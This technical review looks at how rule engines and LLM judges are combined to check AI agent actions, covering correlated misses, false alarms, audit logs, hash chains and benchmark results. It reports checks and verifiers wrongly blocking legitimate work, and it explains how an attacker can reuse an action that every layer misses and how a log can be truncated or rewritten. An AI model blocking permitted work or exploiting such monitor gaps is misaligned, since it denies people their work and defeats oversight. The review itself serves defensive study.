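| Actions it adds to those caught by the three Claude judges | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers when paired with a Claude judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

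This judge is by far the most accurate, and its mistakes look unusually independent, if review counts as a catch, but it is ordinary if review counts as a miss. Yang calls all five changes reversals, which is too strong for the last row, where the gap between this judge's pairs and the others only halves. Still, in all five cases, counting review as a catch favors the judge that most often leaves the decision to someone else.

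The right count depends on what happens after an order is escalated. If a manager at the purchasing company reads each order and refuses the bad ones, the escalation is a catch. It is a miss if the manager approves everything, or if the software lets an order through when nobody answers. Yang's study had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show how often an escalation would have stopped a harmful action.

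### Limits of the result

Rules help only if they fit the actions they check. In two of Yang's collections, the rules missed about 6% of the actions they should have blocked, but the developers had tuned the rules on one collection and added rules after finding failures in the other. In the third collection, which includes cloud accounts, databases and software packages, the rules missed 46 of 87 actions, or 52.9%. A rule layer with that miss rate lets through about half of what a judge misses, even if their errors are fully independent.

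The difference between rules and judges is also less certain than it appears from the combined figures. Within each collection, pairing the rules with a judge scored higher than pairing two judges, but the confidence intervals overlapped. In two of the three collections, the rules and the judges tended slightly to miss the same actions, but the tendency was not statistically significant. Yang also tested whether the errors were close enough to independent to be treated as such, and the data did not establish that they were.

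Results were weaker still on another team's collection of risky pieces of shell code. Every layer missed most of them, and the errors made by the rules and a judge were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

It isn't clear why the judges miss the same actions. Yang estimated how hard each action was by counting how many of the other layers missed it. Difficulty explained between 31.8% and 61.8% of the extra overlap, depending on which layers the estimate included and how review was counted. The rest could come from a weakness that language models share, or from difficulty that the estimate didn't capture. Disguised commands, such as encoded ones, don't seem to be a shared weakness, because two judges missed them together less often than other actions, but the number of cases was small.

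Nobody in the study was trying to defeat the checks. An attacker needs to find only one action that every layer misses, such as one of the seven that got past both the rules and the judge. The attacker can then repeat that action, so the joint miss rate of 1.25% offers no protection against it.

### False alarms accumulate

Under deny-overrides, a single false alarm is enough to stop a legitimate action, so another check can only keep the total the same or increase it. If k checks each wrongly deny a share f of harmless actions, and do so independently, together they deny

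1 − (1 − f)^k.

If any one of ten checks can block an action, and each wrongly blocks 2% of harmless actions independently of the others, together they block about 18% of harmless actions. If all ten block the same harmless actions, the total stays at 2%. Overlapping errors therefore reduce false alarms, although they increase misses. A check that works differently from the others can catch violations they miss, but it can also block harmless actions they would allow.

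Yang's data offer some evidence that separate evaluators make separate mistakes. On 246 harmless actions, the rules and the DeepSeek judge each raised 17 false alarms, 6 of which they shared. Together they would have flagged 28 actions, or 11.4%. Each of the other four judges shared at most one false alarm with the rules.

Adding up each evaluator's false alarms can also underestimate the total when the evaluators run together. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven chatbot defenses against harmful prompts, rather than checks on agent actions. The defenses ran on 100 harmless prompts, first one at a time and then together. Refusals by either a defense or the chatbot's own model counted as false alarms, and with no defense running, the model refused 8% of the prompts.

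| How the researchers obtained the figure | Share of harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Highest rate for one defense | 0.39 |
| Prompts that at least one defense refused when tested alone | 0.60 |
| Prediction if the defenses refused independently | 0.81 |
| All seven defenses running together | 0.83 |

Because the defenses often refused the same prompts, the share refused by at least one of them was 0.60, well below the 0.81 that independence predicts. Running the defenses together canceled out that advantage, because the combined system refused another 23 prompts that no defense had refused when run alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to two defenses that change how the model produces its answer, which gave the remaining defenses different material to work on. One adds an instruction that makes refusals more likely, and the other replaces the prompt with several altered copies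 and takes a majority vote.

Action checks that only return verdicts can't interact in this way if each receives the same request as before, because deny-overrides never denies an action that every check allows. Evaluators that modify requests can interact this way, for example when one reduces a payment that another requires to match a quote exactly. The company should therefore measure false alarms with all its evaluators running together in their final order.

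### Bounds that don't assume independence

If a company has tested its evaluators only separately, it doesn't know how far their errors overlap. Bhardwaj and colleagues set out what it can still guarantee. Suppose there are m components, and component i gets its part right with probability pᵢ. However the failures overlap,

max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all right) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₘ).

The lower bound is the worst case, in which no two components fail on the same task, so their failure rates add up. The upper bound is the best case, in which the weakest component fails on every task that any other component fails on. Bhardwaj and colleagues use this classical inequality as the starting point for a tighter bound.

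Suppose the company uses deny-overrides to combine three LLM judges for outgoing email, and each correctly allows 90% of harmless messages. Between 70% (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 − 2 = 0.7) and 90% of harmless messages go out, depending on how much the judges' mistakes overlap. If their mistakes were independent, 72.9% would go out.

The bound is much less useful for misses. Without information about overlap, we know only that two checks together miss no more than the better one misses alone. For the rules and the judge in Yang's example, this guarantees a joint miss rate of at most 10.5%, although the measured rate was 1.25%. Testing each check separately therefore can't show that the second one adds anything. The lower bound on success can also be uninformative. For four components that are each right 75% of the time, it is 4 × 0.75 − 3 = 0.

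To get a tighter bound, the company has to measure how often components succeed together. Suppose both judges in each pair of email judges allow 85% of harmless messages. Of the 90% that the first judge allows, the second stops 5 percentage points and the third stops 5. Even if they stop different messages, at least 80% pass all three. The guaranteed minimum therefore rises from 70% to 80% and the upper limit falls to 85%, which rules out the 72.9% predicted by assuming independence.

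For larger sets, Bhardwaj and colleagues use a linear program, a standard method for finding the smallest or largest value a quantity can take under a list of constraints. The program finds the lowest probability that all components succeed, across every pattern of overlap that fits the measured rates. It uses confidence intervals for those rates because they come from a limited sample.

In a test of the method, four instances of the same model worked on 717 tasks. The method used the success rates of individual instances and pairs to calculate that all four would succeed on at least 24.6% of the tasks. Adding the rates for groups of three raised this lower bound to 41.2%. All four actually succeeded on 53.3% of the tasks, so the bound held but underestimated the actual rate.

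A company that can run all its evaluators on the same recorded actions can count the joint misses directly and compute a confidence interval, without using the linear program. For 7 joint misses among 560 actions, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 2.6%. This interval requires no assumption about how the two evaluators' errors overlap, but it does assume that the 560 actions are a random sample of what the agent will do. The linear program is useful when only some groups of evaluators, and not the whole set, have run on the same tasks.

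Another option is to fit a statistical model of how failures overlap, but Bhardwaj and colleagues show that such a model can be wrong in ways that individual and pairwise success rates can't reveal. They constructed two cases with the same success rates for each of three components and for every pair, but all three succeed together 39.2% of the time in the first case and 33.0% in the second. The fitted model was right for the first case and wrong for the second.

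In the second case, the model's guarantee, which should hold 95% of the time, held in 72 of 200 simulations with 250 tasks each. With 2,000 tasks it held in only 2 of 200, because the extra data narrowed the estimate around the wrong value. The guarantee from the linear program held every time.

These guarantees apply only to the mix of tasks, the model versions and the arrangement of components in the test. If the company replaces the model behind one of its email judges, it has to measure the joint rates again, even if the new judge is more accurate on its own.

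## What can an auditor reconstruct from the record?

Without a record of what each evaluator decided, no one can count how often two evaluators miss the same action or find out how a single bad payment got through. An auditor investigating a payment has three separate questions: what the system decided, which rule or evaluator was responsible, and whether the same inputs would produce the same decision again.

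*Brain API* (2026), which describes a control system for agents, compares the system's decision record with a log that holds one proposed action and one verdict. An auditor could answer all six test questions from the decision record but only two from the log. The designers chose the questions as well as the record, so this result is weak evidence about other systems. They also reproduced all ten decisions they tested from the record alone, by picking the highest-ranked option that had passed the policy. This confirms that each choice follows from the recorded policy results, but it would not reveal that the policy engine had passed an option it should have refused.

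*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests how often it is wrong to assume that a record is sufficient because it exists. It uses 64 synthetic cases, most with some evidence deliberately removed or altered, such as the approval or the rule that applied. Treating any trace linked to the decision as sufficient was wrong in 75% of cases, and treating any signed or hash-chained record as sufficient was wrong in 50%. Solozobov's method, which checks each needed fact separately, never called an insufficient record sufficient, but its average accuracy on the individual facts was 56.25%. Because Solozobov chose what to remove or alter, these percentages don't estimate how often real logs are insufficient.

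### What the record has to hold

To answer all three questions, an auditor needs the following.

| The record needs | Without it |
|---|---|
| The action exactly as the system checked it | The auditor can't tell that a $107 payment was $95 when it passed the check |
| The policy version | The auditor may judge Monday's payment by a limit that changed on Tuesday |
| The stored facts that the check read | The auditor can't tell whether the running total stood at $90 or $180 |
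| Every verdict, including errors | A rule that failed with an error looks like a rule that didn't match |
| The combining rule | One allow and one deny could lead to either decision |
| The final effect | A denied payment that went out by another route looks as if it never happened |
| For an LLM judge, the model version that actually ran | The auditor may test a different model |

Suppose the purchasing agent has spent $180 today and proposes a $90 payment for toner. A single engine could write this record, in which all the values are invented:

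```
record       1042
time         2026-10-05 15:12:08
agent        purchasing-agent
action       pay_invoice(account 4471, amount 90, invoice T-318)
policy       version 12
facts read   spent_today = 180           (budget, revision 77)
             4471 is on supplier list    (suppliers, revision 9)
             no confidential text        (file labels, revision 31)
derivation   supplier rule: 4471 is on the list        -> permit
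             daily limit: 180 + 90 = 270, above 250    -> forbid
errors       none
combining    deny-overrides; an error counts as a deny
decision     deny
effect       no request sent to the payment service
```

With four evaluators, the same denial produces four records and a fifth from the combining rule.

| Component | Facts read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amount evaluator, version 3 | None | Not applicable, because $90 is below $100 |
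| Daily-total evaluator, version 5 | Total of $180 (revision 77) | Deny, because $270 exceeds $250 |
| Supplier evaluator, version 2 | Supplier list (revision 9) | Allow |
| Data evaluator, version 8 | File labels (revision 31) | Allow |
| Combining rule, version 4 | The four verdicts | Deny; no request sent |

Each of the five records also needs the number 1042 and a hash of the payment request. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from data, and any change to the data produces a different one. If all five records contain the same hash, the evaluators judged the same request.

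The engine's record is easier to check as a whole. The auditor loads version 12 of the policy, supplies the recorded facts and compares the result with the recorded decision. With the four evaluators, the auditor can see immediately that the denial came from the daily-total evaluator, so finance has to explain it. Finance can also recompute that verdict from the total and the amount, without access to the supplier list or the file labels.

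The responsible evaluator is harder to identify when the system has wrongly allowed a payment, because no record shows which evaluator should have denied it. The auditor has to compare each verdict with that evaluator's specification, and may find that every verdict was correct because nobody had written a rule against the payment. With a single engine, the auditor has to search the policy for the same gap.

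### Joining the evaluators' records

Evaluators may read their facts at different moments. Suppose the supplier evaluator reads its list at 15:12:04 and finds account 4471 on it. Procurement removes the account a second later. At 15:12:07 finance corrects the day's total from $180 to $90, and at 15:12:08 the daily-total evaluator reads the corrected figure. Both evaluators allow the payment, and both verdicts replay correctly. But the account was never on the list while the total was low enough. An auditor can discover this only if the records contain the revision of each fact and the time of each change.

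One remedy is to collect the facts first and give every evaluator the same copy. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a prototype that does this for agents that change cloud infrastructure. Before any evaluator runs, the system assembles the proposed change, the relevant facts, the policy versions, a risk rating and the widest permission it may grant. He and Yu call this structured record a justification proof, although it is not a mathematical proof. Each evaluator signs a verdict together with a hash of the record. The system keeps every verdict and any objections, so an auditor can distinguish a unanimous approval from a contested one.

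The prototype also shows why the record should include the combining rule. It has seven evaluators in five classes, such as policy, risk and simulation. A low-risk change needs three approvals from at least two classes, and a high-risk change needs four from at least three classes. Three approvals and no rejections would approve a low-risk change but send a high-risk one to a human. An auditor with only the verdicts couldn't tell which outcome was correct.

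Complete records in the prototype had a median size of 11.2 kilobytes. The tests used 10,000 simulated changes, and He and Yu caution that even a perfect score for complete records would show only that the prototype followed its own recording rule in a controlled setting.

### Running a decision again

An auditor can replay a decision by evaluating the recorded action again, without carrying it out or running the agent. Replaying it with the original policy and facts tests whether the recorded decision was correct. Replaying past decisions with a newer policy shows which ones would change.

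According to Solozobov, two commercial products, from Styra and Permit.io, already run past requests for ordinary access control through a modified policy. An agent's decision can depend on the written rules and on other factors, such as the model version, the prompt and the list of available tools. Solozobov found no product that reconstructs a decision from all of these.

Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, proposes a compact record for replay. Fatmi works at Faramesh Labs, which makes the system. Entry i in the log is

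rᵢ = (i, H(A), v, H(S), d, t, H(rᵢ₋₁)),

where A is the action in a standard form, v is the policy version, S is the stored state that the policy reads, d is the decision, t is the time and H is the hash function. The last item is the hash of the previous entry. In Fatmi's example, an agent proposes an email under version 12 of the policy, and the system holds it for approval. Replaying the email with the same policy and state produces the same hold, while a stricter policy or a changed state produces a denial.

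When a human approves a held email, the system adds the approval to the state and evaluates the email again, rather than releasing it directly. An auditor would therefore find two entries for an approved email, one for the hold and one for the permission.

Fatmi's claim that replay needs no data beyond the record holds only if the record includes the objects behind the hashes. An auditor can use H(S) to confirm that a saved copy of the state is genuine, but can't recover the state from the hash. If the purchasing company kept only the hashes, it could prove that the total had some particular value at 15:12 but couldn't find out what the value was. Keeping the full state puts whatever confidential material the checks read into the log. *PerceptFence* (2026), a filter for AI assistants that can view a shared screen, avoids this by logging its decisions without the text on the screen. An auditor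 then can't check from the log alone whether the filter judged the text correctly.

Converting actions to a standard form makes them easier to compare because requests with the same meaning get the same hash. In a test on one computer, 10,000 variants of a request all produced the same hash. The test doesn't cover the opposite mistake, in which requests with different effects get the same hash. One of Fatmi's examples drops a trailing space from an email, which is harmless. If the conversion also dropped a leading zero from an account number, the record would no longer identify where the money went. The record should therefore also include the original request.

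Writing an entry took a median of 0.71 milliseconds in the same tests, which used synthetic actions. Fatmi also replayed past actions under a stricter policy and reports, without giving a figure, that a "non-trivial" number of permissions became denials.

### Why a judge's explanation isn't a derivation

The engine's record for the toner payment contains the line "180 + 90 = 270, above 250". Anyone can check that this step follows from the recorded facts and the rule. An auditor can only partly check the reasons an LLM judge writes, like the ones in Google's logs. For example, the model might write that it denied an email because the recipient is outside the company and the attachment seems to contain prices. The auditor can check whether both claims are true, but not whether they led to the verdict. The model might have produced an equally plausible explanation for allowing the email.

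The reason and the verdict may also change on replay. Solozobov describes replay divergence, in which software processes the same log again but produces different results because the model or the prompt has changed. A model's name in a configuration file doesn't show which version ran. In Yang's study, for example, one judge used two versions of Opus. The record needs to include the version that the provider reports with each response and the full text that the judge received. Even then, the provider may have withdrawn that version by the time an auditor needs it.

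Engineers can limit the problem by storing the judge's output as one of the facts. If a rule denies any email with a risk score above 0.5 and the judge returned 0.7, the auditor can confirm that the rule required a denial. To check whether 0.7 was a reasonable score, the auditor would have to run the judge many times on the saved text. If 19 of 20 runs score above 0.5, the denial was typical for that judge, though it could still be wrong.

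### Making alterations detectable

A record is little use if the person under investigation can edit it. In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the previous entry, as in the last item of Fatmi's formula. If someone changes a $400 payment to $40 in entry 7, the hash of entry 7 changes and no longer matches the copy stored in entry 8. Deleting or reordering entries in the middle of the chain causes the same kind of mismatch.

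A hash chain still passes verification after entries are cut off the end. *PerceptFence* acknowledges that its check accepts a log with its last entries missing, and even an empty log. Someone who controls the log can also change an entry and recompute every later hash, leaving no mismatch. The company can guard against both by regularly giving the latest hash to an outsider, such as its auditor. A shortened or rewritten log then won't match the auditor's hash, although entries made since the last handover can still be removed or changed undetected.

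Fatmi accordingly calls the Faramesh log tamper-evident rather than tamper-resistant, and assumes that the software writing the log is trustworthy. *OpenKedge* (He and Yu, 2026) makes a similar assumption by leaving compromise of the event log out of the threats its design covers. OpenKedge, the system underneath He and Yu's later prototype, links the agent's request, the facts, the policy decision, the permission granted and the outcome in one chain.

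OpenKedge records outcomes, but the Faramesh log contains only decisions, so an auditor would need the payment service's own records to learn whether a permitted payment went through. He and Yu repeatedly tested OpenKedge with 10,000 concurrent proposals and got identical logs each time, which is evidence that the system behaves consistently. They also state that the chain allowed them to reconstruct decisions in every scenario, but they give no figures and describe no test in which an outsider tried to do so with only the log.

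#### Signed facts from separate sources

A hash chain protects an entry only after the system has written it, so it does not help if the system wrote a false total. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes that independent services sign the facts on which a decision depends, much as a pharmacist relies on separate authorities for a doctor's license and a patient's record.

Applied to the purchasing company, the proposal would work like this:

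1. The agent declares that it wants to pay $90 to account 4471, and a central hub issues a random identifier for this request.
2. The agent asks finance's service for the day's total and procurement's service for the status of the account. Each service signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The hub verifies the signatures, the identifier and the expiry times, then applies a fixed policy to the signed facts. If a required answer is missing, it refuses the payment.
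4. The hub either makes the payment or issues a narrow permission to make it, and adds the decision to a hash-chained log.

The agent carries the answers but can't forge them, because it doesn't have the services' signing keys. It also can't reuse an old answer, because that answer has a different identifier. A successful payment produces a signed receipt, which the policy for a later action can require. For example, the company could forbid the agent from closing an order until it has the payment receipt.

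An outsider can then check the signatures and reapply the policy without relying on the company's word. The signatures also help trace errors. If procurement's service wrongly declared an account approved, a single engine and a supplier evaluator would both have applied the policy correctly to a false fact, but the signature would identify procurement's service as the source.

Salfeld-Nebgen has published a proof of concept but no measurements. A valid signature shows only that someone with the service's key signed the fact, which may still be false. The fact can also become outdated before its validity period ends, so Salfeld-Nebgen suggests keeping that period short or checking again immediately before the action. Neither stops two simultaneous payments from relying on the same signed total, so the daily limit still needs an atomic reservation.

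### What a complete log leaves out

A log of decisions has no entry for an action that never reached a check. The company can look for such actions by comparing the log with records that the agent's software doesn't produce. If a payment on the bank statement has no matching permission in the log, either the payment bypassed the check or the log is incomplete. This comparison is harder for data, because no outside party keeps a list of every file that left the company.

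In tests of Faramesh, Fatmi reports that none of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded. Fatmi also reports 99.93% coverage when nobody was trying to bypass the system, where coverage is one minus the share of attempts that executed without valid authorization. By that definition, about 7 in 10,000 attempts executed without valid authorization. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test introduced on purpose, so the measure may also count requests that never ran. The two results are difficult to reconcile without a separate record of what executed.

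Some violations don't appear in any single entry, even when every action is logged. If three permitted $90 payments together exceed the daily limit, an auditor can find the violation by adding up the entries. When a violation spans two agents, the auditor must also combine their logs. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank whose advisory and trading sides must not share information about pending deals. An advisory agent reads confidential deal data and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, but the exchange may pass deal information to the trading side. The auditor needs to know that the advisory agent read the data before it delegated the task. Faramesh guarantees a complete order of entries only within one organization or policy domain. If the bank keeps the two sides in separate domains, the auditor can establish the order from the logs only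 where one entry explicitly refers to the other.

### The legal duty to keep records

Article 12 of the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires high-risk AI systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. This requirement doesn't apply yet. Solozobov gives its start date as December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products covered by Annex I. An amending law postponed the requirement to these dates. That law took effect on July 27, 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

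Kaptein and colleagues describe high-risk systems as those that make or support consequential decisions about people's rights, safety or access to services. An agent that buys toner is unlikely to qualify, but the same enforcement software might also govern an agent that screens job applicants. Article 12 is about recording events and doesn't require that an auditor can replay each decision, so a company could comply with it and still keep a log that doesn't let the auditor answer the third question. Conversely, Solozobov notes that a record can be sufficient to reconstruct a decision without being legally adequate, and that legal adequacy depends on the jurisdiction and the facts of the case.

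## How well do the designs work when they are measured, and what do they cost?

The purchasing company could compare the two designs fairly if it had a complete record of past actions. It would replay those actions through a single engine and through its four evaluators, with the same rules, stored facts and enforcement point. If one design stopped more bad payments or fewer good ones, the difference would have to come from its structure.

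No published experiment appears to have compared different structures for the check while holding everything else constant. Millstone and colleagues gave every configuration the same records and found far fewer failures with OBPE than with no boundary, but they did not compare OBPE with another structure. Li and Wang changed only the structure of the agent, not that of the check. The remaining evidence is partial, and most of it comes from people testing systems they built. The main exception is *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), which does not promote an enforcement product.

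### The same facts, judged by rules, code and a language model

In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) implemented one policy in three ways. The first is a set of declarative rules that state what to deny, and a solver works out which rules apply. The second is ordinary Python code that tests conditions in a hand-chosen order. The third is an LLM judge with the policy in its prompt. All three received the same facts and returned decisions in the same format.

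Each version judged 20 scenarios, 12 with a single action and 8 with a combination of actions. In one combination, the agent reads records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub, an outside service. Either action is acceptable alone, but together they could send the records outside the company.

All three versions judged all 20 scenarios correctly. Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios alongside the rules, and they acknowledge that the result shows only that each version implements the intended policy. It doesn't show how well the policy would cover a real agent's behavior. Removing parts of the hand-ordered code was more informative than this test.

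| Version | Single actions correct | Combinations correct |
|---|---|---|
| All three complete versions | 12 of 12 | 8 of 8 |
| Code without reasoning about data flow | 12 of 12 | 4 of 8 |
| Code simplified further | 10 of 12 | 2 of 8 |

Without data-flow reasoning, the code allowed four combinations it should have denied, yet passed every single-action test. The purchasing company would miss the same kind of error if it tested its data evaluator only on single emails and never on an email sent after the agent reads a confidential file.

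Ravindran and Deochake argue that declarative rules suit combinations best because nobody has to put the conditions in the right order. The test doesn't establish this, since they removed the data-flow reasoning only from the hand-ordered code, which had judged all eight combinations correctly when complete. The test does show that some component needs a rule about data flow. That component could be a single engine or one evaluator with access to the history.

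The LLM judge also depended on explicit rules. Without the runtime rules or the table of risky combinations in its prompt, it made five mistakes in the 20 scenarios, although it still had all the facts. Four of them were denials of legitimate work.

The versions differed more when deciding which of 16 tools to admit, eight of which were malicious. Using the tools' descriptions, system calls and trial runs, each version rejected six malicious tools and no harmless ones. With added facts from an analysis of the source code, the declarative rules and the judge each rejected seven malicious tools and two harmless ones. The hand-ordered code rejected all eight malicious tools, but also five harmless ones. The source code analysis detected powerful capabilities, such as running other programs, that harmless tools also have.

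A larger comparison, again by a system's own developers, uses the recorded coding sessions from the tests of *ActPlane*. The table compares ActPlane with the three checks at the tool call, all enforcing the same rules. A violation counts as corrected if the system detected it and the agent then complied.

| Check | Violations corrected, of 114 | False alarms, of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge at the tool call | 44 | 28 |
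| Text patterns at the tool call | 38 | 28 |
| Fides, which tracks data flow at the tool call | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane in the kernel | 86 | 18 |

The three checks at the tool call performed about equally well, though one was a language model and another a list of patterns. ActPlane did better mainly because it caught violations that a tool call doesn't reveal, so the result supports where it places the check rather than a particular way of organizing the rules.

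### One branch of the policy or all of it at once

*Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to changing only the structure. Jev-Guard is a small language model adapted to pick an answer from a list instead of writing text. Its policy is a tree with 73 leaves, each holding the rules for one subject, such as phishing, vulnerable code or a particular law. Starting at the root, the model chooses a branch at each level until it reaches a leaf, then judges the action under that leaf's rules. Administrators can edit the tree without retraining the model.

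Software that calls Jev-Guard must specify the kind of review and, for legal reviews, which law applies. Given this information, the model reached the right leaf in 93.10% of 1,000 tests. Choosing among all 73 leaves in one step was correct in 92.40%, so the tree gave no clear advantage in finding the right rules.

Hu and colleagues then compared the tree with a single prompt that contained all 73 sets of rules. Of the 128 test cases, 86 were labeled safe or unsafe.

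| Result | Tree | Everything in one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe cases missed, of 50 | 28 | 11 |
| Safe cases flagged, of 36 | 1 | 7 |
| Mean time per case | 205 ms | 725 ms |

The single prompt caught more unsafe cases, but it was slower and raised more false alarms. This is weak evidence for judging everything at once, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy extends to zero, the long prompts exceeded the length used to train the model, and the list of possible answers changed along with the structure. Choosing the wrong leaf doesn't explain all the tree's misses. In 41 legal cases, the tree always led to the right leaf, but the model judged only 18 correctly, compared with 33 when it had the whole policy. The tree also differs from a composition, because one model answers every question and no team can test its own part separately.

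Jev-Guard correctly classified the safety of 93.72% of the 7,033 cases in the main set. Results on a broader collection of tests varied widely by task.

| Task | Cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a request is authorized | 2,966 | 98.85% |
| Find vulnerable functions in code | 24,777 | 96.86% |
| Recognize phishing | 6,236 | 94.58% |
| Recognize abnormal web traffic | 1,222 | 83.14% |
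| Find vulnerable functions in paired examples | 862 | 50.00% |
| Apply HIPAA, the US health privacy law | 107 | 39.25% |

A hospital that chose Jev-Guard for its overall accuracy could therefore get wrong answers on most questions about patient data.

These figures also measure diagnosis rather than enforcement. A separate permission check decides whether the action goes ahead, and it doesn't use the leaf's rules or the verdict reached under them. Hu and colleagues separated the two because harmful material can have a legitimate use, as when an investigator saves a phishing email. But when an administrator tightens a rule in the tree, only the diagnosis changes, not what the agent is allowed to do.

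### Can a judge apply a whole written policy?

Im ran 2,160 customer-service conversations from the τ²-bench benchmark, which Yu and colleagues and Sankar and colleagues also used. Two people labeled 120 of them. They decided separately whether the agent had handled the task correctly, complied with the policy, and been right to change or not change the customer's data. Im compared their labels with pass-or-fail verdicts from LLM judges, the benchmark's own scoring, and a rule that checks only whether the agent changed data when the task called for it.

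No evaluator judged policy compliance better than a baseline that always answers "compliant", which agreed with the human labels at a rate of 0.688. The four main evaluators scored between 0.595 and 0.672. The strongest judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.599 without the policy document and 0.460 with it. A comparison of its verdicts shows that the document made the judge much stricter.

| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | Without the policy | With the policy |
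|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a forbidden change that it passed, of 11 | 6 | 0 |
| Fully correct conversations that it failed, of 55 | 11 | 40 |

Part of the poor score on compliance comes from the method. Each evaluator gave one verdict on the whole conversation, so when it failed an agent that followed the policy but botched the task, that counted as an error about compliance. The human labels are also uncertain, since the two labelers agreed on compliance in 65% of cases at first and in 74% after narrowing the question to whether the final outcome complied. Finally, the evaluators read finished conversations, whereas an enforcement point judges a single action before it runs.

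The simple rule caught all 11 forbidden changes, but largely by definition, because a change counted as forbidden only if the task didn't call for it. The rule caught only 24 of the 53 conversations in which the agent made the wrong decision about changing data. Most of the others involved an expected change with the wrong content or timing.

Im proposes checking policies clause by clause. To assess compliance with a whole policy at once, a judge must interpret the document, work out what the agent should have done, and assess the outcome. Software could instead test clauses against individual events, and people could handle the clauses that need interpretation. Software would check the purchasing company's rule on approved suppliers against a list, while a manager might apply a rule against "unreasonable" prices. This is similar to using a set of small evaluators, but Im didn't test it.

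#### Why the gates didn't clearly help

Im tested gates, in which an LLM verifier reads the policy and checks each change before the agent makes it. In the strictest version, the system blocks a change that the verifier keeps rejecting. Without gates, agents made forbidden changes in 11.1% of conversations. The strictest version produced no statistically significant reduction in that rate.

Gating even seemed to make one of the two models worse on the retail tasks. In matched runs, 17 decisions about changing data were right without gates and wrong with them, while only 4 were wrong without gates and right with them. This difference was also not significant after Im corrected for the number of tests.

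Judging by the logs, the cause may be that the verifier didn't receive all the information it needed. In one run, it rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because it couldn't confirm that the order was still pending. The tool had returned the order's status, but the status began at character 950 and the verifier received only the first 800 characters. In another run, the verifier never received the part of the conversation in which the customer had logged in. Im confirmed the problem in these two runs and didn't measure how much of the overall result it explains.

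A clause-by-clause check would fail in the same way if nobody supplied the order's status, so the simplicity of each check doesn't guarantee that it will help. But Im's gates used a language model to apply the whole policy, so their results don't show that clause checks fail. On the same benchmark, Yu and colleagues found that their compiled rules greatly reduced violations, though they were testing their own system.

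### Several small guards on one agent

Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a combination of guards more directly in *Guardian Agent Bench*. Most of them work at Vectara, which sells an agent platform. They ran three guards in parallel in front of an agent's tools. One checks the arguments of each call, another looks for a required call that the agent has skipped, and the third looks for irrelevant or repeated calls. If any guard flags a problem, the agent receives the combined feedback and can try again. If the problem persists after two retries, the system blocks the call and alerts a person.

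The benchmark has 580 scenarios in areas such as email, finance and customer service. Without the guards, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 429 and failed in 151. The guards turned 30 of the failures into successes (19.9%) and wrongly blocked 2 of the successes (0.5%), so the success rate rose from 74.0% to 78.8%. Across six models, the guards added 2.8 to 7.7 percentage points. Safety instructions in the prompt added at most 5.5 points and slightly lowered one model's score.

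All three guards run on a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Naik and colleagues call them rule-based. The same model helped write the scenarios and then graded the agents, so a guard could have improved the score because its judgments resembled the grader's, though the grader's judgments matched people's in 56 of 60 sampled cases. Naik and colleagues didn't test each guard alone, so we can't tell from the result whether three guards work better than one prompt covering all three questions.

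The guards also address mistakes in using tools more than policy violations. For example, none of them would enforce a $250 daily limit. But they do check for missing calls, which most enforcement doesn't, because an ordinary monitor can only deny actions the agent proposes. In these tests, 45.8% of Claude Opus 4.5's failures came from never making a required call.

*MAS-Guard* (2026) reports how much each layer contributed in a system for groups of agents. Without checks, 27.1% of attacks succeeded. Fixed checks on routing, format and capabilities lowered this to 26.4%, a difference within the margin of error. A guard on each agent, used alone, lowered it to 7.8%, and adding checks on the topics of messages between agents lowered it to 5.1%. These figures also come from the system's developers. The guard on each agent provided most of the protection, so the number of evaluators is a poor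 measure of a composition's safety.

### Delay per action

Fixed rules add very little delay. According to their developers, Microsoft's toolkit and FORGE both typically decide in under 0.2 milliseconds. Four such engines in sequence on one machine would therefore take less than a millisecond. With 100 rules loaded, *ActPlane* slowed its test workloads by at most 8.4%, though no rule blocked anything during that test.

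A full Jev-Guard review took about 240 milliseconds on average:

| Stage | Mean time |
|---|---|
| Find the right leaf | 88 ms |
| Judge the action under its rules | 71 ms |
| Decide whether to permit it | 75 ms |

An agent that makes 20 tool calls would therefore wait about five seconds in total. In a test with a working agent, Jev-Guard's permission check took 1.33 seconds per ordinary task, compared with 4.80 seconds for an LLM judge that had the same information.

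An LLM judge also uses more tokens when its policy is longer. Putting all 73 of Jev-Guard's policies into each request took between 12,742 and 27,318 tokens, whereas ToolGuardian's judge, with a much smaller policy, used an average of 2,748. A company with a long policy could save time and money by dividing it among several judges, but only if it can tell which judge an action needs. The guards in Guardian Agent Bench don't select a judge for each action, so every step requires three extra model calls.

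All these timings come from the systems' developers, who used different machines and workloads. They are comparable enough to distinguish a system that takes a fraction of a millisecond from one that takes seconds, but not to rank two rule engines by speed.

### Legitimate work lost

Developers report lost work in different units, which are easy to confuse. Tether's false-alarm rates of 2.3% and 5.0% are shares of recorded runs, while other systems count individual actions. If a check wrongly stops 2% of harmless actions, and its mistakes are independent, it interrupts about a third of runs with 20 harmless actions. The effect on completed tasks may be smaller because an agent can often find another way to finish.

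In the test that produced the timing figures, agents completed 51 of 64 ordinary tasks with Jev-Guard and 57 of 64 with the LLM judge. Jev-Guard declined 25 proposed actions and the judge declined 3. The difference in completed tasks could be due to chance. The test also can't show whether Jev-Guard's stricter checking improved safety, because it detected no violations with either guard or when the same agent ran without one.

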